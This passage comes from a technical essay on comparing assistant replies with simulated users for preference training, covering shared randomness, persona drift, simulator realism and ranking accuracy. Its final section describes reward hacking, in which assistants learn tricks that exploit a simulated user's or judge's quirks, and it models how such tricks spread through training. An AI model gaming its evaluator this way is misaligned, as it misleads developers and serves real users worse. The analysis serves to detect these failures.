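The size of the correlation depends on how much of the variance in scores the shared part explains. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, a study of assistants whose tools fail at random, Sakib (2026) calls this fraction the *luck share*. If the luck share is λ, comparing attempts with the same failures is as precise as making 1/(1 − λ) times as many comparisons between attempts whose failures are drawn independently.

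Sakib's formula is for repeated attempts by one assistant, whose average reaction to a failure is the same in every attempt. Two different replies may suit different users. Suppose one reply is written for a user who wants to keep the punctuation and the other for a user who wants it removed. Any user who suits one reply will suit the other badly, so the correlation between the branches' results is negative, and using the same user in both makes a single comparison noisier. A developer can check for this in a pilot by running, say, eight users several times in each branch and checking whether the users with good results in one branch also have good results in the other.

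### Goals and traits

CollabLLM (Wu et al.) already scores all the candidate replies at a given turn against the same hidden goal. A goal that is hard to satisfy lowers both branches' scores, so most of its effect cancels when the two are compared.

Their prompt leaves other traits open. It tells the simulated user to reflect the user's level of knowledge, mention personal preferences and occasionally make mistakes, but doesn't specify any of these, so the model can play a beginner in one rollout and an experienced programmer in the next. A developer can sample these traits before the branches split and write them into the prompts for both branches, for example "knows basic Python, has never heard of tokenizers, and gives up after three questions".

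The traits should describe how the user reacts without fixing the reactions themselves. If the developer fixed the turn at which the user leaves, an assistant could ask five questions in a row without making the user leave sooner. If the developer instead fixes how many questions the user will tolerate, the user can leave earlier in the branch that asks more. Fixing the user's messages is even more restrictive and has the problem described for REFUEL with stored questions.

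### When the same persona becomes a different user

If the prompt leaves out a trait, the model has to infer it from the conversation, including the assistant's reply. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. Comparing the two conversations then means comparing two kinds of people, even though both conversations started from the same persona.

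For the tokenizing request, if the assistant asks a detailed question about tokenizers, the model may play a user who knows what they are and can answer, which makes asking look good. If the assistant writes code immediately, the same prompt may produce a user who can't tell what is wrong with it. A real person's knowledge doesn't depend on which reply the assistant chose, so the simulator is biased differently in the two branches, and averaging over more rollouts won't remove that difference.

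To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things the assistant can't have changed. In one experiment, an assistant discussed a book either positively or negatively. The researchers then asked the simulated user about race, citizenship, politics and whether they had heard of the book before, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one question couldn't affect another. For most models they used 100 personas and 30 trials per persona. The answers differed between the two conditions, and the size of the difference varied a good deal between models. In a similar experiment with films, two of the smaller and older models showed very little drift.

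Choosing the trait in advance solves this. Lin and colleagues ask for the trait after each version of the conversation, pick one of the answers at random, and write it into the persona for both. Drawing from both versions matters because a trait taken only from the technical conversation would make the user an athlete in both branches.

Adding traits often reduced the drift, but the effect depended on the trait. In an experiment with survey questions, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift for several models before more relevant traits brought it down. In the conversations about books and films, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved. The measured effect of the assistant's behaviour changed over the first few rounds of added traits and then settled.

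To compare branches, the developer could ask the simulated user how many years they have been programming. Two finite samples of answers will differ somewhat even without drift, so the developer should also compare two batches from the same branch. Two ordinary replies to a coding request would probably cause less drift than the opposite instructions about the book that Lin and colleagues gave their assistants. But if one reply is a clarifying question and the other is a finished program, that difference suggests different users.

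### The randomness behind each word

Even with the same goal and traits, the simulated user words its messages differently from one rollout to the next. A developer who controls how the model samples words can share this randomness too. One common method, the Gumbel-max method, draws a random number u(t) for every word t in the vocabulary and picks

next word = the t with the largest log p(t) + u(t)

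where p(t) is the probability that the model gives the word. If both branches use the same numbers and the probabilities are the same, they get the same word. Small changes in probability often make no difference either. If the choice is between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the numbers select the first, they will select it again at 0.7 and 0.3.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare different models on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, the method needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at the same precision. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

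These savings are for single-letter answers, where the shared random numbers stay aligned. A user's message is longer and follows different text in each branch, so the same random numbers apply to quite different probabilities. For example, the likely first words are "yes" and "no" after a question, but more like "thanks" and "it" after a block of code. Once one message has an extra word, every later number also applies to a different position in the sentence.

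Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, show that changing one name can change a story even when the random numbers stay the same. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated everything after that sentence with the original random numbers. The new story matched the original word for word for a while, but then the captain wished for her lost love instead of reaching for the treasure. In a larger test, they replaced one word in each answer to 2,000 questions and regenerated what followed. For both models tested, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did. Shared randomness therefore still has some effect after one changed word, but two conversation branches usually differ by a whole reply, which is a larger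 change than these tests made.

They also point out that setting the same random seed isn't enough when a model resumes from texts of different lengths, because the random numbers no longer line up. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of reuse always raises the probability of the word that came up the first time. But the same word can express a different reaction in another branch. If one reply asks "Should I remove the common words?" and the other asks "Should I keep the common words?", answering "yes" to both gives opposite instructions.

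### Tying chance to events

Other simulations have the same problem with random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) discusses models in which many simulated individuals interact, as in an epidemic. If an intervention changes who becomes infected, the simulation uses its random numbers in a different order, and events unrelated to the change get different draws. The paper's solution is to derive each number from the event it belongs to.

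Sakib does this for tool failures. Whether a call fails depends on the tool, the record it concerns and how often the assistant has made that call, but not on the call's free text, so rephrasing a request doesn't change whether it fails. A developer could treat a simulated user similarly by having a program randomly decide, before the branches split, whether the user will answer a first clarifying question and whether they will notice a bug. The program would use each decision only if the question or bug comes up, and the model would choose the user's words.

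Sakib's training results are mixed. Sakib trained a small assistant on back-office tasks such as refunds and address changes, using shared tool failures in three runs and independent ones in another three. Sharing raised final success in every pair of runs, by 5.1 points on average, but missed the learning-curve target that Sakib had registered in advance. When the noise came from a grader that wrongly failed correct work, sharing made almost no difference. Sakib also constructs a case in which sharing reduces the variance of score differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the training update, so making comparisons less noisy doesn't guarantee faster learning.

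Using the same random numbers in both branches also changes how often each branch wins. In the tokenizing example, the question wins 31.5% of independent comparisons, loses 16.5%, and ties the rest. Suppose instead that one random number between 0 and 1 decided both outcomes, so that the question succeeded when the number was below 0.70 and the immediate code succeeded when it was below 0.55. The question would then win 15% of comparisons, never lose, and tie 85%. The average gap is 0.15 in both cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues derive this pattern for one-word answers. In their ranking, Llama 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent sampling, but Llama 8B alone was first with shared sampling.

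### One goal can reward a lucky guess

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Guessing scores 1.0 if the guess is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.6. Asking takes some of the user's time and scores 0.8 either way. Asking is better by 0.2 on average, but if the developer draws one goal for the simulated user and uses it in both branches, guessing scores higher in half the comparisons.

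More rollouts with that hidden goal don't help. The assistant sees only the prefix, so the value that matters is the average over all the goals a user with that prefix might have. If the hidden goal happens to match the guess, the guess scores 1.0 in every rollout and beats asking, which is true for that user but not necessarily on average. Giving each branch its own single goal doesn't help either, since the guess would still be right half the time.

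The remedy is to draw several goals that fit the prefix, run the same set in both branches, and average before choosing a winner.

| Goals drawn | Comparisons in which the guess wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.5% |

With three goals, the guess wins only if it is right for all three. If the developer knows there are just two meanings and they are equally common, running each once gives the exact gap. This also solves the problem of the two opposite guesses about punctuation, because each guess is tested with one user it suits and one it doesn't.

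For a fixed number of rollouts, using a new goal for each one is better than repeating the same goal. Suppose scores in the example also vary from rollout to rollout with a standard deviation of 0.3. With nine rollouts per branch, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.42 with one goal, 0.27 with three goals and 0.19 with nine. The developer would learn more about an ambiguous request from CollabLLM's three rollouts if they had three different goals.

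DPO has the same problem here as in the guessed-code example. If the guess is right for 60% of users, its average score is 0.68, which is still worse than asking, but it is preferred in 60% of the labels when each label is based on a single goal. Training on score differences avoids this, as long as goals occur in realistic proportions across similar prefixes.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the remedy among the published systems, because their labels already cover several interpretations of each request. They drew these interpretations from questions that annotators had answered differently. The resulting systems improved by 5% on F1, which measures how well a system's answers match the full set of expected answers.

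In other tasks, the extra goals are harder to get. The coding problems in CollabLLM come with tests for one version of the function, and a version that keeps the punctuation would need its own tests. A language model can propose other goals that fit the request, but a plain list doesn't show how common each one is. If nine in ten people mean the same sport by "football", giving both sports equal weight makes asking which one the user means look much more useful than it is. Having several goals matters most at the start of a conversation, because each answer from the user rules some of them out.

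### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

A simpler way to make rollouts agree is to run the simulated user at temperature zero, as Lattimer and colleagues do, so that its messages hardly vary from one run to the next. But the branch value is an average over the different ways users might react, and repeating a single reaction can't represent that average.

Suppose 60% of simulated users answer a clarifying question and the other 40% write "just do whatever is normal". The code works 90% of the time after an answer and 30% of the time otherwise, so asking succeeds 66% of the time overall. Writing the code immediately succeeds 75% of the time. At temperature zero, the user always answers the question, so asking appears to succeed 90% of the time. That makes asking look 15 points better than writing the code immediately, when it is actually 9 points worse.

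At an ordinary temperature, the developer would see some rollouts fail and know that the result was uncertain. At temperature zero, the simulated user reacts the same way in every run, so the developer can't see that the result depends on which reaction happened to rank highest. This turns random error into systematic error, which more rollouts can't reduce.

Always taking the most probable next word leaves only one path, and that path may not be the most probable kind of reaction. If sampled messages start with "Yes" 40% of the time and with "No", "Nope" or "Not" 20% of the time each, the simulated user will always say yes under this rule, even though 60% of those messages refuse.

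Temperature zero is easier to defend if the developer varies the goals and traits in the prompt. The rollouts then still cover different users, although those users differ only in the ways the developer thought to write down.

### Reusing the same users throughout training

A fixed set of many users avoids the problem of the single path. Ng and Jordan (2000) made the original argument for this in *PEGASUS*, a paper on choosing a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. A simulator normally draws random numbers as it runs. Ng and Jordan instead draw the numbers beforehand and store them with a starting situation as a *scenario*. Each policy then has exactly one outcome in a given scenario. They evaluate every policy on the same scenarios and choose the one with the best average, so no policy wins because it got easier draws.

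A policy may do well on those scenarios but not on others. Ng and Jordan prove that, for problems with two possible actions, a limited number of scenarios is enough to estimate the value of every policy accurately at once. The number needed depends on how flexible the set of policies is, measured by the largest number of situations in which it can produce every possible combination of actions. It doesn't depend on how complicated the simulated world is.

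This result gives little reassurance about language models, which are flexible enough to learn a separate response for each of several hundred prefixes. If every training user who mentions football means American football, the assistant can learn to assume that meaning. It can also learn which requests in the training set come from users who dislike questions.

Even choosing among finished assistants can overfit to a fixed set of simulated users. Suppose 100 versions are equally good overall, but each suits some users better than others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per user. On a fixed set of 50 users, the highest-scoring version will score about 0.11 above its true average.

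For training, a developer should therefore use the same simulated users for every branch in a comparison and draw new ones for the next comparison. Sakib does this with tool failures, giving all attempts in a group the same failures and drawing new ones for each group. A batch then contains fewer distinct failure patterns than it would if each attempt drew its own. Stored preference data can't be refreshed this way. The offline version of CollabLLM trains eight times on the comparisons from its 500 conversations per task, and any label decided by a lucky draw of the user's goal stays the same each time.

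A fixed set of simulated users is more useful for testing, because running every version of the assistant with the same users makes differences between versions easier to measure. This works as long as none of those users appear in training and the developer doesn't use the same set to choose among too many versions. Testing with new users from the same simulator will show whether the assistant has memorized its training users, but not whether it has adapted to that simulator.

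## How simulated users differ from people and when that changes the ranking

Running the same simulated users in both branches makes a comparison more precise, but the result may still not hold for real people. Simulated users differ from people in many measurable ways. Most of these differences matter for a preference label only if they help one reply more than the other.

### When an error cancels

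An error that adds the same amount to both branch values leaves the gap unchanged. Other errors shrink the gap without reversing it. Suppose that with people, one reply succeeds 75% of the time and the other 66%, but simulated users are more patient, which prevents half the failures after either reply. The success rates become 87.5% and 83%, and the gap falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5. DPO can still learn the right preference, but a label needs about 2.4 times as many rollouts to be equally reliable. An assistant trained on score differences learns a preference half as strong as it should be.

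The label goes wrong when the size of the error depends on the reply. The invented success rates in the temperature-zero example were 75% for immediate code, 90% for a question that the user answers and 30% for one that the user doesn't. Suppose people answer 60% of questions, so that asking succeeds 66% of the time, as before, but simulated users answer 95%.

value of asking with simulated users = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

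Asking a question scores 0.12 higher than the alternative with simulated users but 0.09 lower with people, so adding simulated rollouts makes the comparison more likely to pick the wrong branch. Under a normal approximation, the branch that asks wins 76% of simulated comparisons with ten rollouts per branch, 88% with 30 and 99% with 100.

The difference in bias between the two branches is

(0.95 − 0.60) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.21

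An error in how a simulated user behaves matters more when the outcome depends more on that behaviour. A simulated user who says "thank you" three times as often as people do may be harmless. Even a relevant error doesn't always change the label. In this example, the two replies are equally good when 75% of users answer the question, so if 80% of real users answered, the simulator would exaggerate the benefit of asking but still pick the right reply.

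A developer who knows which behaviour matters can easily correct for it. They can measure how often people answer such questions from logs of real conversations, without branching, and then weight the answered and unanswered rollouts by that rate. Because only five in 100 rollouts would go unanswered, the developer would need to instruct some simulated users not to answer. The correction assumes that people's answers are as useful as simulated ones, and it fixes only the behaviour the developer thought to measure.

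### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared language models with people living in the United States as the customer in τ-bench, using GPT-5.2 as the assistant and the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

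| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for identification, the person wrote only a name and a postcode, had to supply a user ID after the lookup failed, and finished after eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed which item and order it meant, and finished after three turns. A window that is long enough for a simulated user can therefore be too short for a person.

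The gap may be wider with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had a language model check how well participants played their roles and kept only the conversations that passed, which probably removed some of the least cooperative people. The participants were also paid, and they weren't returning a purifier they had actually bought.

Asking the simulator to behave more like a person did not help much. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. An overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and simulated success rates became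 a worse guide to real ones.

The choice of simulator also affects the assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The paper also compares simulated users with people on 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels run from tasks that failed in all five simulated runs to tasks that succeeded in all five, so the simulated success rate necessarily averages 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the differences at individual levels were much larger and went in both directions. With people, tasks that never succeeded in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

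Selection explains part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although three tasks per level is a very small sample. Task-specific errors largely cancel when both branches share the same task, but a developer can't correct simulated scores by subtracting the same constant from each.

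The value of a reply also depends on who the user is. In the same study, success rates were 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older AAVE group had only 22 participants. Differences among young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

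The causes of failure differed too. The assistant took the right action with wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 32.2% of simulated conversations and 45.8% of those with the older speakers of African American Vernacular English. Repeating the details back and asking for confirmation might therefore help those speakers more than it helps a simulated user. The researchers also reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 simulated ones, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. A reply that prevents users' mistakes would therefore look less useful in simulation than it is with people. Both points about replies are inferences, because the study compared whole tasks, not alternative replies.

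### Helpful users can favour either reply

Cooperative simulated users can make questions look too good, but they also make hasty answers look too good because they help to repair those answers.

In a real session described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a user who wanted a program that draws an aiming mark over a computer game complained that the mark's colour was "just like not updating". In a simulated version of the session, the user told the assistant which property the program was calling incorrectly and which file to fix. That simulator, GPT-5.6-terra, put code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

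In a modified version of the invented example, the immediate code is right half the time. When it is wrong, a person's vague complaint leads to a working repair half the time, so the value with people is still 0.75. A simulated user who names the faulty line gets a working repair 90% of the time, which raises the value to 0.95.

| User | Question first | Code first | Better reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
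| People | 0.66 | 0.75 | Code |
| Simulated user who answers readily | 0.87 | 0.75 | Question |
| Simulated user who answers readily and finds bugs | 0.87 | 0.95 | Code |

The simulated user in the last row is the least realistic, but it gives the right label because both values are too high by about 0.20. If a developer stopped it from finding bugs, it would be more like a person but would give the wrong label. Making a simulated user more realistic therefore does not always improve the comparison, and a developer who changes the simulator's prompt needs to recheck the labels.

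### Why assistant models make poor users

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that role-played simulators are wordy and polite because developers trained the underlying models to be assistants. A good assistant is thorough, explains its reasoning and supplies whatever the other side needs, while many users do none of this. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the fine-tuned simulator UserLM, finds that better assistants do not make better simulated users.

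*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations by UserLM and six role-played simulators with about 1,000 real ones on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. Each simulator got a summary of a real user's task and talked to GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the role-played simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102 and UserLM wrote 90. UserLM's messages were short partly because the researchers, on its makers' advice, regenerated any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25.

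The role-played simulators also gave much more praise. Liu and colleagues sorted user messages by the feedback they contained, such as praise, complaints or none, and measured what share of the labels would have to change for the simulated mix to match the real one. That share was 6.7% for UserLM and between 25% and 45% for the role-played simulators. Giving a role-played simulator a detailed persona made it reveal far more about its supposed life, which made it less like real users in that respect.

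The comparison somewhat favours UserLM because it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that also supplied part of the test. Still, training on people's messages appears to fix much of what prompting doesn't. UserLM follows goals poorly. In the customer-service test, where the user has to keep to detailed instructions, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave it 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.1 and 92.7 for one group of people compared with another. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

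The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated roles rather than to realism, so a low success rate does not show that a simulated user is realistically difficult. If the simulated user loses track of the goal, both of the replies being compared tend to fail, which hides any real difference between them.

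MIMESIS-9B, another trained simulator, shows a similar split in the tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues. It scored 82 out of 100 for reproducing the behaviour of a population of users, close to the best simulator's 87. But it scored 61, the lowest of the six simulators, for keeping to the goals, requirements and manner of the particular user it represented. Branch comparison usually needs both, because a branch's score depends on a specific hidden goal and the simulated user's reactions have to be typical of people.

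### When simulated users vary too little

Simulated users can match real users on average and still bias a comparison because they vary too little. Suppose real users tolerate between one and five questions, with each limit equally common, so the average is three. An assistant that asks three questions loses the 40% of users whose limit is one or two. If every simulated user tolerates exactly three, the assistant loses nobody. The simulation therefore overrates the branch with three questions relative to a branch with none, which is unaffected.

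The same fault is hard to notice because it also makes the scores vary less. In the example where people answer 60% of questions and simulated users answer 95%, the variance of a single score after the question is 0.22 with people and 0.11 with simulated users. A developer who judges the result by how little the simulated scores vary will trust it too much, as at temperature zero.

Tennenholtz and colleagues measured this loss of variation on WildChat. A language model read real conversations and described each user's goal, manner or way of thinking. Another model then played users from these descriptions, and a judge scored how well both the real and the simulated users matched them. The simulated users matched the descriptions of how they think more closely than the real users did, with an average score of 0.90 compared with 0.72.

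Simulated users' scores were also less spread out than people's. Entropy, which is higher when scores are spread over more levels, was 1.10 for people and 0.64 for simulated users. For descriptions of manner and goal, it was 1.04 for people and 0.73 for simulated users. The scores rate how closely users fit a description, so their spread is only indirect evidence of how much the ends of conversations vary.

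Prompted users also varied less in how they worked towards their goals. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, while prompted users did so in fewer than 20%. Prompted users were two to four times as likely as real users to start with a highly detailed request. Telling the simulator to keep conversations short brought their length close to the real average but did not change these patterns.

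Data from Dou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much variation between users a developer should expect. They have 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35.3% of the pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. For scores of 0 or 1, the share of pairs that disagree is twice the variance, so the standard deviation between people was about 0.42. The sample is small, but a simulator whose scores hardly vary on such problems is probably missing many of the differences between people. Raising the simulator's temperature may not help, because it can vary the wording of an answer without changing whether the simulated user answers at all.

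### Labels taken from finished conversations

Fine-tuned simulators can instead vary too much. Tennenholtz and colleagues trace this to training on labels taken from finished conversations, the same practice that hid the better item in their shop example. A label such as "easily frustrated" may reflect the earlier assistant's bad answers more than the user's temperament. A simulated user given that label then becomes frustrated with a new assistant even if every reply is perfect.

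A theorem in the same paper describes how fast the mismatch grows. For a user with label z, it compares the probability of each message when the user talks to the new assistant with the probability that the simulator gives it:

W = ∏ₜ P_new(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) / P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z)

W is the weight that a simulated conversation would need in order to count correctly, and it would always be 1 if the simulator were right. If the ratio at each turn has a variance of at least η, then over T turns

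variance of W ≥ (1 + η)ᵀ − 1

With η = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after two turns and 1.59 after ten. 100 ten-turn rollouts would be worth no more than 39 correctly sampled ones, by the usual approximation for weighted averages. This holds even if the simulator has learned the old conversations perfectly. The theorem applies to the weights, not the scores, so a developer may see stable scores that still need a large correction.

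The researchers used the number of words users wrote to shopping assistants as an observable sign of the problem. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. With the usual labels, the variance in the simulated users' word counts was 1.8 times the human variance in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns.

Two changes nearly removed the excess. The simulator first predicted the user's current state, such as mood and intention, from the conversation so far, and it also saw the assistant's instructions. The ratio for the longest conversations fell to 1.07. When the assistant was extremely brief, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, the usual simulator wrote 25.4, and the improved one wrote 11.8. This remedy suits branch comparison because the developer normally has the assistant's instructions.

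### How well simulators rank assistants

The most encouraging evidence comes from ratings. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on maths tutoring and half on writing documents. People chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant afterwards. GPT-4o then simulated users on the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants.

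With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user, with details such as message length, style of feedback and existing knowledge, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

If the ratings are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.77 means that the simulator ranks two items in the same order as people do about 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a correlation of 0.61. But each item is an average over many conversations in one of 27 groups, each of which combines an assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document. Some of these groups differ a great deal in quality. In the writing task, the main difference people saw was that the small Phi-3 models were worse than the rest. Two replies by the same assistant at one point in a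 conversation will usually be much closer in quality than these groups are.

Some of the agreement may also come from the profiles rather than the simulator's reactions, because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator then imitated. If a student struggled because the tutor explained badly, the profile describes a student who struggles, and the simulated student will probably struggle with that tutor again. Branch comparison has no finished conversation to extract a profile from.

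Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had assistants build things such as games and web applications. For each simulator, they ranked nine assistants by the simulated users' reactions and compared the ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 separate sessions per assistant. The most accurate ranking came from a simulator that used the SimulatorArena method, which put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as real users. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched on only 26 pairs, although it scored higher for realism both across the population and within individual sessions. Developers therefore can't rely on realism to choose the simulator that ranks assistants best.

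### A simulated user who favours one side

The same researchers also tested published methods for evaluating simulated users. They gave a simulator ten deliberate faults, one at a time, such as pursuing a different goal, writing in the wrong language or approving broken work, and checked whether the methods gave the faulty versions lower scores.

The set of measures from SimulatorArena and the set from SWE-Together, a test for coding assistants, each detected six of the ten faults. The set from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none, but the count slightly disadvantages it because it is a single number, while a set got credit if any one of its measures detected the fault. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it with such faults in mind.

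None of the four published sets detected the simulator that was instructed to favour one assistant. It excused that assistant's errors, accepted imperfect work and gave warmer feedback, while its goal, requirements and style stayed the same. People also had trouble detecting the fault, and raters asked which of two conversations contained it were right 53% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right.

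Favouritism is the most serious of the ten faults for comparing branches. A simulator that is too polite or writes in the wrong language is obviously unrealistic, but it may affect both replies alike. Favouritism affects them differently, so it doesn't cancel out in the comparison, and each conversation still looks plausible when read alone. It can also arise without an instruction. For example, a simulated user that reacts more warmly to confident replies than to cautious ones would bias every label that compares the two, and an assistant could learn to exploit that bias.

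Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected the favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of assistants with real users' ranking. When all the favoured assistant's conversations were faulty, this comparison separated faulty sets of conversations from sound ones almost perfectly, while the best published measure did little better than chance. A developer comparing two new replies can't easily use this method, because it needs a large record of how real people reacted to each one, which new replies don't have.

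Simulated users can also fail to favour the better assistant. In one session, a person wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. In simulated versions of that session, one assistant produced both image files, and another only wrote instructions for making them with a different tool. The simulated user, who had no special instructions this time, called both results "perfect".

If a simulated user overrates two branches by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same unless the ratings reach the top of the scale. When both do, and the final score depends on the user's verdict, the branches tie even if one is better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's overall ratings of conversations were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, which leaves less room to tell a good reply from a bad one. A developer can check for this without recruiting anyone by deliberately spoiling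 one of two identical replies and seeing whether its score falls.

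## How assistants learn to exploit a simulated user

A quirk in the simulated user is only a measurement error while developers are just comparing replies, but once they train on the comparisons, the assistant can learn to trigger it. Suppose the simulated user with the tokenizing request answers "Could you tell me more?" by reciting its whole hidden specification, while a real user would more likely reply "Like what?" An assistant that learns to open with "Could you tell me more?" will write correct code in nearly every training conversation but waste a turn in many real ones.

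*Simulator exploitation* is learned behaviour that scores well because the simulated user reacts in ways real users don't. Simulator bias exists before any training, and exploitation enlarges it because training moves the assistant towards the replies that the simulator overrates most. This can happen without the assistant recognising that the user is a language model, since it only has to produce the rewarded wording more often.

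### Telling exploitation apart from other failures

A gain in training that doesn't carry over to people can have several causes. Three checks help to separate them.

| What training taught the assistant | New rollouts with the training simulator | New judge, same transcripts | Real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents of lucky rollouts | Gain disappears | No gain left to judge | No gain |
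| Tricks that work on the judge | Gain stays | Gain disappears | No real improvement |
| Tricks that work on the simulated user | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain disappears, because people react differently |
| Skills that suit one kind of user | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain only with people who behave like the simulated user |
| Manipulation | Gain stays | Gain stays | Some people react as the simulated user does, at their own cost |

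In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small Qwen judge wrote at excessive length, repeated earlier turns and asked needless clarifying questions. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. When comparing branches, a developer could easily mistake the extra questions for the intended result.

Models can learn such tricks quickly. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained the simulated users rather than the assistant, using a fixed scorer to rate how natural they sounded. Within 75 training steps, the simulated users had maximized the score by writing much longer messages and holding shorter conversations. To prevent this, the paper retrains the scorer at regular intervals on their latest conversations.

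Exploitation is hardest to distinguish from narrow training, in which the assistant learns real skills but only for one kind of user. Either could explain a poor result with an unfamiliar user, and the result may also have nothing to do with training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a clear, cooperative simulated customer, then tested it with a customer whose sentences each had a 40% chance of being replaced by "inaudible". The trained model's success rate fell by 12.7 points, from 53.9% to 41.2%. The untrained model's fell by 14.7 points, from 46.7% to 32.0%, so the trained model's drop doesn't show that it had come to depend on the cooperative customer. The masked customer is harder to serve with or without training, and training improved results with both customers.

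If an assistant does better with the simulator it trained with, that is also weak evidence of exploitation. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained assistants with two simulated users of different sizes. After four passes through the training data, each assistant did better with its own user, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. In another of their experiments, three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so a lead of this size at one point in training may be chance.

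A better test changes only the suspected reaction. The developer keeps the training simulator but makes it answer "Could you tell me more?" with "like what?", then runs the trained assistant again. If the gain came from the specification that the simulator used to give in reply, most of it disappears. An assistant with real but narrow skills keeps its gain, since the gain didn't depend on that reaction. To show that people don't react as the original simulator did, the developer also has to ask some people the same question.

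### How a quirk spreads through training

A simulated user may have quirks that raise the assistant's score, such as giving away hints, quickly agreeing with a wrong answer, or ending the chat early enough to avoid a length penalty. Replies that trigger these quirks win their comparisons. Training then makes such replies more common in the next round of conversations, where they win again.

The formula behind REFUEL shows how fast this can go. In each round, the ideal update multiplies a reply's probability by exp(η Q), apart from a constant, so the odds of using a trick grow by a factor of

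exp(η · simulated gap)

Suppose 1% of replies contain the trick at first, the trick raises the simulated score by 0.2, and η is 5. The odds that a reply contains the trick then grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round.

| Rounds of training | Replies with the trick | Pairs in which only one reply has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |
| 4 | 36% | 46% |
| 6 | 80% | 32% |
| 8 | 97% | 6% |

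By the eighth round, nearly every pair has the trick in both replies, so the comparisons hardly measure it any more. A developer who looks only at the gaps between chosen and rejected replies will see nothing unusual. The comparisons are now mostly between versions of the trick, which favours whichever version triggers the quirk most reliably.

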